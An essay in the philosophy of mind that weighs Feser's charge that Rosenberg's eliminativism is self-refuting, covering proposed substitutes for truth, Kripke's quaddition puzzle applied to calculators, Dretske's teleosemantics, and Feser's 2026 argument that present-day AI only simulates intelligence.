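In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality*, Rosenberg himself raises the objection that if nothing is about anything, his book isn't about anything either, so why read it? The blog post *A Guide to Reality, Part 14* (2014) quotes his answer that the book is rearranging the reader's neural circuits, not "conveying statements", to replace "inaccurate disinformation" with "accurate information". He suggests that readers think of this as correcting a map.

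Reading rearranges neural circuits, but so does reading a book on astrology. Rosenberg's answer therefore depends on the word "accurate", and the blogger asks how information can be accurate if it isn't about anything. In the comparison with maps, a street plan with a bridge in the wrong place is a bad map of Paris, but nothing is wrong with it as a pattern of ink, and it might fit another town perfectly. We can't call a map accurate until we know what it is a map of, and Rosenberg says that nothing in the brain determines what its circuits are about.

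### "Eliminativism without Tears"

Rosenberg made a more systematic attempt in the paper "Eliminativism without Tears", which Feser answered in three blog posts in August 2013. According to Feser, Rosenberg calls the charge of incoherence "powerful" and "serious" in the paper. Rosenberg still rejected the simple version of the charge, and in a magazine interview from about the same time he again complained of "puerile self-refutation arguments". But he now took seriously the objection that eliminativists cannot do without concepts that presuppose meaning.

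Half of Rosenberg's paper argues that eliminativism is true. Feser (2013) suggests that this is because, if the evidence is strong enough, readers will have to concede that there is some coherent way to state the view, even if Rosenberg has not found it.

Rosenberg's first argument relies on the distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so. He holds that neither can be analysed in terms of the other, and Feser agrees. A sea slug has only know-how, and Rosenberg thinks human brains work the same way, so he concludes that humans have only a very complicated know-how. Feser answers, as he had in his series on the book, that this follows only if one already accepts Rosenberg's materialism. He imagines pebbles and driftwood that happen to form the words "FOUR SCORE AND SEVEN YEARS AGO". The shapes match the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but only Lincoln's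 words mean anything. Feser admits that Rosenberg would say the two differ only in their causes, so the example illustrates their disagreement but doesn't settle it.

The second argument is that no naturalistic theory can specify exactly what a thought is about. Besides the disjunction problem, Rosenberg raises a problem about distance. When someone sees a rabbit, the causes of the resulting brain state include the rabbit, the light it reflects, the image on the retina and the signals in the optic nerve. A theory that appeals only to causes gives no principled reason to say that the brain state is about the rabbit rather than another of these causes. Feser thinks Rosenberg is "absolutely right" that naturalism cannot be reconciled with determinate content, meaning content that is exactly one thing and not another. He concludes that naturalism is false, because he thinks nobody can coherently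 deny having thoughts with determinate content.

Feser argues that the key terms in Rosenberg's defence are ambiguous between real and as-if intentionality. If "misinformation" involves real intentionality, Rosenberg can use it to distinguish error from truth, but he denies that real intentionality exists. If it involves only as-if intentionality, he can use the word consistently, but calling something misinformation is then like saying that a ball "wants" to roll downhill. Any substitute for truth has to avoid both problems.

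### Cognitive suicide, and the reply that it begs the question

Lynne Rudder Baker called the eliminativist's predicament "cognitive suicide". She argued in *Saving Belief* that if nobody has beliefs, nobody asserts eliminativism or accepts it for good reasons, and it becomes unclear how anyone could be mistaken in rejecting it.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian gave a more technical argument in *The Status of Content* (1990). In his sense, a thought or sentence has content if it has a truth condition, which is how the world must be for it to be true. He pointed out that the best arguments against mental content depend little on thoughts being mental, and would count equally against the content of sentences. He considered two things that someone who denies content might say about a statement such as "Anna's thought is about rain".

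One reading is that all statements about content are false, just as chemists now consider it false that wood contains phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire. Rosenberg invites this reading when he writes, in a passage that van Woudenberg quotes, that beliefs and desires have "all the reality of phlogiston or epicycles". But a statement is false only if it has a truth condition that the world does not meet. If statements about content are false, they have truth conditions, and so there is content.

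The other is that such statements are neither true nor false, because they do not state facts. Boghossian replied that this makes sense only if truth is a real property that some meaningful, grammatical sentences are not eligible for. Someone who denies that anything has a truth condition cannot believe in such a property, because whether a sentence is true depends on its truth condition.

Michael Devitt and Georges Rey defended the eliminativist, though both accept that thoughts have content. Devitt used the name "transcendentalism" for attempts to prove that content exists from the mere fact that someone denies it. He objects that the critic finds a contradiction only by interpreting the eliminativist's words by a truth-conditional theory of meaning, which she rejects for all words, including her own. The contradiction is between what she says and what her critic believes about language,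 so it doesn't show that her own position is inconsistent. Churchland makes the same point with his story about the vitalist.

Devitt and Rey argued, against Boghossian, that eliminativism is simply the claim that nothing has referential or truth-conditional content. They found none of the doctrines Boghossian attacked to be both incoherent and plausibly attributable to eliminativists. An eliminativist can deny that there is content without classifying statements about content as false or as failing to state facts, just as someone can deny that there are witches without having a theory of what sentences about witches mean.

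This is a good defence against the charge of formal contradiction, but it does not explain why the eliminativist's sentence "Nothing has content" is better than "Some things have content". Feser's five-step argument, reposted as *Incoherence Objection against Eliminative Materialist Theories vis-a-vis Intentionality*, concerns this gap. Devitt's complaint does not apply to the argument, because Feser asks the eliminativist to interpret her words by a theory of her own, not by his.

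An eliminativist might answer that there is no agreed theory of meaning, so it is unfair to demand one from her. Feser replies that disagreement among those who accept intentionality is irrelevant, because the eliminativist has to avoid intentionality in every form. He could add that people can use a concept without being able to analyse it, as most of us do with time, but it is much harder to justify using a concept while denying that it applies to anything. Feser therefore puts the burden of proof on the eliminativist to show that her position is coherent.

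### Rosenberg's answer of 2022

Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, accepts most of this burden. He notes that on Searle's view, noises and marks get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them. On Paul Grice's view, what a speaker means depends on nested intentions: the speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief because of that recognition. "I beg your pardon" is literally an apology, but a speaker can use it to mean "How dare you?" If no thoughts have content, neither kind of meaning exists. Rosenberg adds Boghossian's point about truth conditions and concludes that eliminativists owe "a whole new approach to the nature of language", and to truth and falsity.

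Rosenberg's paper contains material for several substitutes, the first based on the idea of a map. Perhaps a brain state can be accurate by having the same structure as something in the world. Rosenberg relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's analysis of what neuroscientists mean by "representation". Shea begins with a task, such as finding its way to food, that an animal performs reliably because natural selection, learning or the task's contribution to the animal's survival has stabilised the outcome. Some of the animal's internal states correlate with features of its surroundings, or form a pattern with the same structure as a pattern outside. Such a relation counts as representation only if the brain uses it and this helps explain why the animal succeeds.

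The last condition matters because almost anything resembles almost anything else in some respect. A crack in a wall may have the same shape as a river in Peru, but nobody's success in finding the river depends on the crack.

Shea thinks he has explained how brain states get their content. Rosenberg accepts the analysis but denies that it involves any aboutness. He notes that Shea sets aside consciousness, justification, the giving of reasons and sentence-like structure, all of which belong to our ordinary idea of belief. In a footnote, he uses Shea's notion to redefine "illusion", one of the words Feser says Rosenberg is not entitled to. He defines an illusion as behaviour whose structure does not match certain real properties of the environment.

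Likeness comes in degrees, whereas a statement is true or false, and *Anxiety about the internal*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives this as a major reason why similarity does not amount to semantic content. An eliminativist might accept degrees of accuracy, as mapmakers do. It is harder to see how likeness could apply to eliminativism itself. A pattern in the brain can match the layout of a maze, but the claim that there are no beliefs does not describe a layout, and no one has said what pattern would match it.

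Feser's dilemma also applies to a rat whose brain state matches one maze and not another. Suppose the rat relies on this match and sometimes goes the wrong way because the match fails. If these facts are enough to make the brain state accurate or inaccurate about that maze, they are enough for intentionality in Feser's sense, and Rosenberg would have reduced intentionality to something physical instead of eliminating it. If they are not enough, he still has no account of accuracy.

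Another possible substitute for truth is success in guiding behaviour. Rosenberg draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's work on signalling games, which David Lewis introduced. In the simplest game, one player sees which of two situations holds and sends one of two signals. The other sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts, and both gain if the act suits the situation. The signals mean nothing at the start. Skyrms used proofs and computer simulations to show that trial-and-error learning or natural selection can turn random behaviour into reliable signalling, even among microorganisms. Rosenberg thinks that human language grew out of signals like these, and that words such as "true" and "false" survived because they helped people with different information coordinate their hunting and scavenging.

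This comes closer than anything else in the paper to describing assertion without mentioning meaning. But success cannot replace truth, for reasons Rosenberg gives. He thinks colour words are useful even though they seriously misdescribe the world. He also calls the local predictive success of folk psychology "literally unrivaled", because for most of history it had no rival. If success made a theory true, folk psychology would be true within that range. Rosenberg sees this and insists that eliminativists must be scientific realists, who do not accept a theory just because it is useful. The blog post *More clarifications on eliminativism* (2006) reports that by the late 1980s the Churchlands were instead moving toward a pragmatism that "dethrones truth". Such a pragmatist can avoid Feser's demand for an account of truth, but can then say only that neuroscience will be more useful than folk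 psychology, not that there are really no beliefs.

Rosenberg also considers deflationary theories of truth, on which "It is true that snow is white" means no more than "Snow is white". On these theories, the word "true" lets people say things like "Everything she told you is true" without repeating it all, but it does not name a property. An eliminativist can therefore call her theory true without committing herself to any relation between thoughts and the world. Rosenberg adds that nobody understands truth well enough to show that eliminativism is incoherent. He cites the liar paradox, which arises from sentences such as "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Philosophers have worked on such paradoxes for over a century without agreeing on a solution.

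The paradoxes show that truth is a difficult notion, but they don't help distinguish sentences from nonsense. A deflationary theory applies only to sentences that already mean something. An eliminativist still has to explain what makes "Snow is white" different from Feser's random string of letters, and would probably have to appeal again to signalling and use.

Rosenberg himself concedes a further problem, which is that deflationary theories of truth deprive eliminativists of "obvious resources" for contrasting a good science of the mind with a bad one. Eliminativists want to say that neuroscience gets something right that folk psychology gets wrong. But on a deflationary theory, a neuroscientist who calls neuroscience true is only repeating neuroscience, just as an astrologer who calls astrology true is only repeating astrology.

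Rosenberg therefore ends with placeholders. He says some real property must explain why the theories of natural science predict so well, and another must explain why theories like folk psychology predict weakly and never improve. He calls these properties "eurt" and "eslaf" ("true" and "false" spelled backwards) and tells eliminativists to start looking for them. Scientists often name something before they know what it is. Biologists spoke of genes long before they knew about DNA, but they could already describe the patterns of inheritance that genes were supposed to explain. Rosenberg identifies eurt by its role in explaining successful prediction, and a prediction is ordinarily a claim about what will happen. He would have to describe prediction without aboutness before the search could begin, so on Feser's terms he has named what Feser asked for but not yet supplied it.

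### Eliminativism as a theory about stories

Another way to help the eliminativist is to treat ordinary talk about the mind as a kind of storytelling, as mental fictionalism does. It is true that according to Conan Doyle's stories Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, although there was no such person. Similarly, it might be true that according to folk psychology Anna believes it will rain, although there are no beliefs.

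Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology*, uses this idea to address a problem he takes from Boghossian. Eliminativists want to be realists about neuroscience, but realism seems to imply that neuroscientific statements represent reality accurately, and eliminativists deny that anything represents. Parent combines the storytelling prefix with a deflationary theory of truth. Statements about beliefs are true only with the prefix, while statements about neurons are true without it. This distinguishes what exists from what exists only in the story, without requiring statements about neurons to represent anything.

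Parent's proposal improves on a bare deflationary theory because it lets eliminativists say consistently which things they take to be real. But it does not explain why claims in folk psychology should carry the prefix when claims in neuroscience do not. Someone who thinks that beliefs are real and neurons are fictional could use the same device. A story also has a meaning, so Feser could ask what makes it true that, according to folk psychology, Anna believes one thing rather than another.

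### "No one has" and "no one can"

None of these proposals gives a complete, non-intentional account of what makes eliminativism better than its denial. This strongly supports Feser's modest conclusion that eliminativists have not shown their position to be coherent, and Rosenberg comes close to conceding the point with his placeholder.

In a post written as an epilogue to his 2013 series, Feser (2013) says that eliminativism "cannot coherently be done", because a consistent eliminativist would have to eliminate the science that supports eliminativism, and then eliminativism too. This is true of science as people now describe it, but whether every possible description of science must involve intentionality is the point in dispute. The failure of Churchland, Rosenberg and Parent to find another description is only weak evidence that there is none. Devitt's complaint also applies here, since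 eliminativists reject Feser's claim that any theory must represent the world.

The dilemma about real and as-if intentionality is a better argument for the stronger conclusion, because it also applies to substitutes not yet proposed. Any substitute either distinguishes getting the world right from getting it wrong, and so is real intentionality whatever the eliminativist calls it, or does not, and so cannot replace truth. But a materialist can accept the first option. If some physical relation makes this distinction, Rosenberg was wrong to say that nothing is about anything, though materialism could still be true. To rule this out, Feser needs to show that no physical relation could make the distinction. The charge of self-refutation does not show this, so he has to rely on the separate argument that physical facts can never give a thought determinate content.

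## What the argument implies about computers and thought

Rosenberg supports his denial of aboutness by comparing brains with computers. A computer can give correct answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, although he says none of its circuits is about anything. He reasons that if a computer can store and use information without aboutness, so can a brain.

Feser replies that the computer's states are about things. Their intentionality is derived, like that of words, because engineers designed the machine so that some of its states would stand for facts about rivers or presidents. Rosenberg would answer that the engineers' own thoughts had no meaning, so they couldn't give the machine any. But he uses the computer to help show that people's thoughts have no meaning, so he can't assume that in describing the computer. Feser concludes that the analogy is circular.

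The computer analogy is circular if it is meant to prove that nothing has aboutness, but it can support the weaker claim that a machine can produce apt answers without any aboutness of its own. Its circuits would switch in the same way even if everyone forgot what the circuits' states stood for. This does not show that people produce answers in the same way, and the machine depends on people who wrote the material it uses.

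### Tree rings, money and sewing needles

Feser also objects to Rosenberg's use of the word "information". Someone who knows a little botany can infer from a tree's 33 rings that it is 33 years old. Following Searle, Feser says that the rings carry information only in the sense that an observer can infer something from them. Without the observer, there are only causes and effects. Each year's growth depended on water in the soil, and it added a ring and thickened the trunk. Nothing in these processes makes the rings a sign of the tree's age any more than it makes the trunk's thickness a sign of the water.

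A materialist can answer that the number of rings matched the number of years before there were any botanists. But this correlation isn't enough to make the rings about the tree's age, because a correlation can't be mistaken. If a tree adds no ring in a year of severe drought, it will have 32 rings after 33 years. Someone who counts the rings may then get the tree's age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake. Rosenberg says brains store misinformation as well as information, so he needs more than correlation to explain how they do so.

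Feser (2013) makes a similar point about symbols. He criticizes the "language of thought" hypothesis, which holds that thinking consists of the brain processing sentence-like structures according to rules. Feser says that sentences are artifacts and exist only by convention. He compares the idea of sentences occurring naturally in the brain to the idea of sewing needles occurring naturally in the bones, purses in the skin or money in the teeth. Someone could use a tooth as money, but it isn't money until someone does.

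Rosenberg rejects the language of thought too, so this argument is aimed at other materialists. They can answer that not every word for a human invention works like "money". People make pumps, but hearts pumped blood long before anyone built a pump. Whether "symbol" is more like "money" or "pump" depends on whether a natural process can give a brain state its content, which the comparison with money does not settle.

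### Addition and quaddition

Feser holds that the concept of a program also presupposes minds. His main argument comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented a function called quaddition, written "quus". If *x* and *y* are both below 57, then *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*. Otherwise it is 5. Addition and quaddition both give 112 for 56 and 56, but for 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5.

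In *Kripke contra computationalism*, Feser (2012) applies this argument to machines. Suppose a calculator has never received a number above 56. Everything it has done fits quaddition as well as addition. If it now gives 125 for 68 and 57, that rules out quaddition, at least if the machine is working properly. But its longer record still fits a function that differs from addition at some higher number, so no finite record is enough to show that it is adding.

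If the calculator gives 5 instead, it could be a faulty adder or a working quadder. A malfunction is a departure from the program a machine is running, so calling the calculator broken assumes we already know which program that is. The programmer could tell us, but the answer would then depend on the programmer's intentions and not on the machine's physical properties. Feser infers that a brain's physical properties cannot determine which program it is running either, and that nobody can therefore explain the mind as a program running in the brain.

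Several programmers objected in the comments. One of them, Vincent Torley, said that people who found a calculator on an alien planet could work out from its logic gates whether it added or quadded. Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, had also appealed to logic gates. He held that there is a determinate physical difference between an and-gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an or-gate, which needs only one. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, answers that nobody can tell from a circuit whether it is an and-gate or something else that is malfunctioning.

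The choice of code causes a further difficulty. Suppose a circuit outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage stands for 1, this is an and-gate, but if a high voltage stands for 0, the same circuit is an or-gate.

The programmers are right that the wiring shows more than a list of past answers does. Given a code, an engineer can use the wiring to work out what the machine will print for numbers it has never received. With a detailed enough description, the engineer could even predict when a wire will burn out and what the machine will print then. But the engineer could not tell from the description that the burnt wire is a fault, because that depends on what the machine is supposed to print, which is the subject of Feser's argument.

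Many philosophers nevertheless think that computation is an objective physical structure. On their view, a machine computes a function if its physical states correspond to the function's inputs and outputs, and would still correspond for inputs it has never received. The paper *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard version of this view can avoid Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. If so, Feser is wrong to say that programs exist only relative to minds.

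A circuit's structure would not by itself give a machine thoughts. The structure is the same whether people call the circuit an and-gate or an or-gate, and it does not show that the circuit's states are about anything. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) asks whether an algorithm is just an internal procedure or must also have a purpose in the world. If it is just a procedure, a computer can run an algorithm without understanding what it is for.

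### Do people really add?

Kripke devised quaddition as a puzzle about people. Someone who answers "125" cannot prove that they have always meant addition by "plus", because their past answers fit quaddition too. Remembering that they said to themselves "I mean plus, not quus" doesn't help, because the same doubt applies to what they meant by those words. Kripke's imaginary sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means.

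In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, the philosopher James Ross (1992) argued instead that some thinking, such as adding or making a valid inference, is not wholly physical, because it is determinate in a way that no physical process can be. He said that a machine adds "the way puppets walk". Its outputs match addition, but they would equally match a function that differs from addition only beyond the expected life of the universe.

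To explain why people are not in the same position as the machine, Ross argues that nobody can coherently deny that people have determinate thoughts. Anyone who says that people only simulate addition must know what real addition would be, and defining addition requires a thought as determinate as adding does. Feser adds that if reasoning only approximated validity, it could not support materialism either.

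Feser also thinks that Kripke's puzzle does not apply to concepts. Nobody can form a mental image of a thousand-sided polygon that differs clearly from an image of a circle, but people understand the difference. Mental images are indeterminate, and Aristotelians count them as bodily anyway. A concept, on his view, is nothing but its content, so there is no gap between the two for a sceptic to exploit. Kripke called an appeal to such a basic state of meaning "desperate" and said it left the state's nature mysterious. Feser replies that a mysterious account is better than an incoherent one.

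Ross's argument is more ambitious than the reductio of Rosenberg's view, since Ross's opponent can accept that thoughts are about things and deny only that their content is perfectly exact. Wein (2013), in *Purity of form and function*, sees no good reason to think that logical thinking requires the "pure forms" Ross describes. Dillard suggests adopting the solution Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein, that people mean addition by "plus" if they use the word as their community does. Feser, borrowing from Searle, asks how people know that by "agreement" with the community they mean agreement and not "quagreement".

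The opponent can answer that thoughts need only be precise enough to distinguish addition from quaddition in the cases that come up. But Ross holds that a valid inference preserves truth in every possible case, including those nobody will ever consider. The form of a valid argument does have this property, but Ross's conclusion also requires that a person's act of thinking settle every case in order to follow that form, which is less clear.

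Rosenberg agrees with Ross and Feser that no physical fact gives a thought exactly one meaning, but he remains a materialist and denies that thoughts have determinate meanings.

### Dretske's bacteria and the poisonous tree

Most materialists reject the premise that Feser and Rosenberg share, and many explain a state's content by its causes. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever regularly causes it, but that would make mistakes impossible. If someone with poor eyesight says "cat" on seeing a dog, the dog helps cause the word, but the word is not about dogs.

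Fred Dretske's version of teleosemantics, which derives content from function, is meant to solve this problem, and Feser goes through it step by step. Dretske begins with natural signs, such as spots on the face that mean measles. A natural sign cannot be wrong. When a faulty doorbell rings by itself, the sound is a natural sign only that current is flowing in the circuit. It wrongly means that someone has pressed the button only because people use doorbells to signal this.

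Dretske next looks for functions that do not depend on people's purposes. Some marine bacteria in the northern hemisphere swim towards magnetic north, which takes them away from the surface, where the water has too much oxygen for them to thrive. A bar magnet can lead them towards that water instead. One could say that the bacterium's sensor then misrepresents where the oxygen-free water is, or that its function is to indicate magnetic north, in which case it has detected the magnet's field correctly.

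To remove this ambiguity, Dretske imagines an animal that can recognise a poisonous tree by its leaves or by its bark. Either one puts the animal into the same internal state, which makes it run away. The state can't indicate just the leaves, because the bark sometimes causes it, so it seems to indicate the tree. But perhaps it indicates "these leaves or this bark", in which case a fake tree with the right leaves would not fool the animal. Finally, Dretske supposes that the animal learns to recognise the tree by its roots, then also by its size. The list of signs keeps growing while the tree stays the same, so if the state has one stable meaning, that meaning must be the tree.

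Feser asks why the state should have one stable meaning rather than a series of meanings that change as the list grows. Dretske could answer that the tree explains the list, since the animal learned to respond to roots of that shape only because they belonged to the tree. This is a good reason to take the tree as the state's meaning, but it doesn't give the state the perfect precision that Ross thinks addition requires.

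Feser also argues that causal theories cannot distinguish the concept of a triangle from that of a three-sided figure, because both concepts apply to the same figures. But a materialist could distinguish them by their connections to other concepts, the first to angles and the second to sides.

These theories have different implications for different machines. A doorbell gets its function from its makers. A language model, a program that its developers train to predict text, is more like the animal that learns, because training adjusts its internal states according to how well they work. The developers chose the training goal, but shepherds also bred sheepdogs for a purpose, and a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is still the dog's own. On a theory like Dretske's, it is therefore an open question whether a language model has states with content, and the answer depends on how its states came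 to play their role.

### What would rule out a thinking machine

The argument that eliminativism is incoherent shows at most that something has aboutness. It does not show whether only people have it or whether dogs and computers do too, so Feser needs further premises to exclude computers.

One of Feser's premises is that a computer is an artifact, so people impose its functions on it from outside, whereas a living thing's functions belong to its own nature. He cannot deny that computers think just because they are material, since on his Aristotelian view material things can be directed toward something, as the head of a match is toward producing flame and a dog's desire for food is toward the food. Feser (2017) introduced an earlier paper in which he connects computation in nature with this Aristotelian philosophy.

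His other premise is Ross's claim that no physical process can amount to conceptual thought. This applies to brains as much as to computers, yet people think. Ross's argument therefore shows only that circuits could not fully explain a machine's thinking, not that a machine could never think. One reader of Feser's blog suggested that God could give a soul to a machine. To rule that out, Feser would have to rely on the difference between artifacts and living things.

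Rosenberg's view, by contrast, gives no reason to rank people above machines. If he is right, neither has thoughts about anything, and they differ only in their circuits and behaviour. Schweizer also favours a naturalistic approach to the mind and gives up intentionality as the mark of the mental. On that approach, a machine could have a mind even if its states were about nothing.

### Feser on present-day AI

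In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) applies his view to current AI systems. He is responding to a *Nature* article in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. They define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", with human beings as the standard example, and say that it does not depend on what a system is made of.

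Feser objects that this definition is too broad to distinguish intelligence from an imitation of it, just as "a yellowish metal" is too broad to distinguish gold from pyrite. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He defends his own definition in *Immortal Souls* (2024), a book on human nature that includes a critique of artificial intelligence.

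Feser argues that AI systems respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings. The letters "love" usually express the concept of love, so a program can produce sensible sentences by following patterns in the letters. He compares AI to stage magic. However convincing a trick becomes, the audience knows it is not real magic because the magician uses ordinary methods. He says this is a conceptual point about how AI works, not a hypothesis to weigh against others on the evidence.

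But people agree that sleight of hand is not magic, whereas they disagree about what is enough for thought. Neurons also respond only to physical properties, namely electrical and chemical signals, yet people have neurons and think. Feser can answer that human beings have more than neurons, but that answer depends on Ross's argument, not on how computers work. Even if engineers designed AI to imitate intelligence, that matters little, because a process can produce something nobody aimed at, as most materialists think evolution did with minds.

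Feser says that AI programs often make mistakes that show a lack of understanding. He adds that more data or better algorithms might remove these mistakes but would produce only "a more convincing simulation", so his objection does not rest on them. AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On Feser's view, these results are still simulation, because even a correct proof is a finite output, like the calculator's 125.

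One reader asked whether there is anything computers will never do because it requires intelligence. The post does not name anything. If Feser's argument makes no prediction about how well computers will perform, their successes cannot refute it and their failures cannot support it. Another reader offered chatbots' circular answers to philosophical questions as further proof that they don't think, and someone replied that people give circular answers too.
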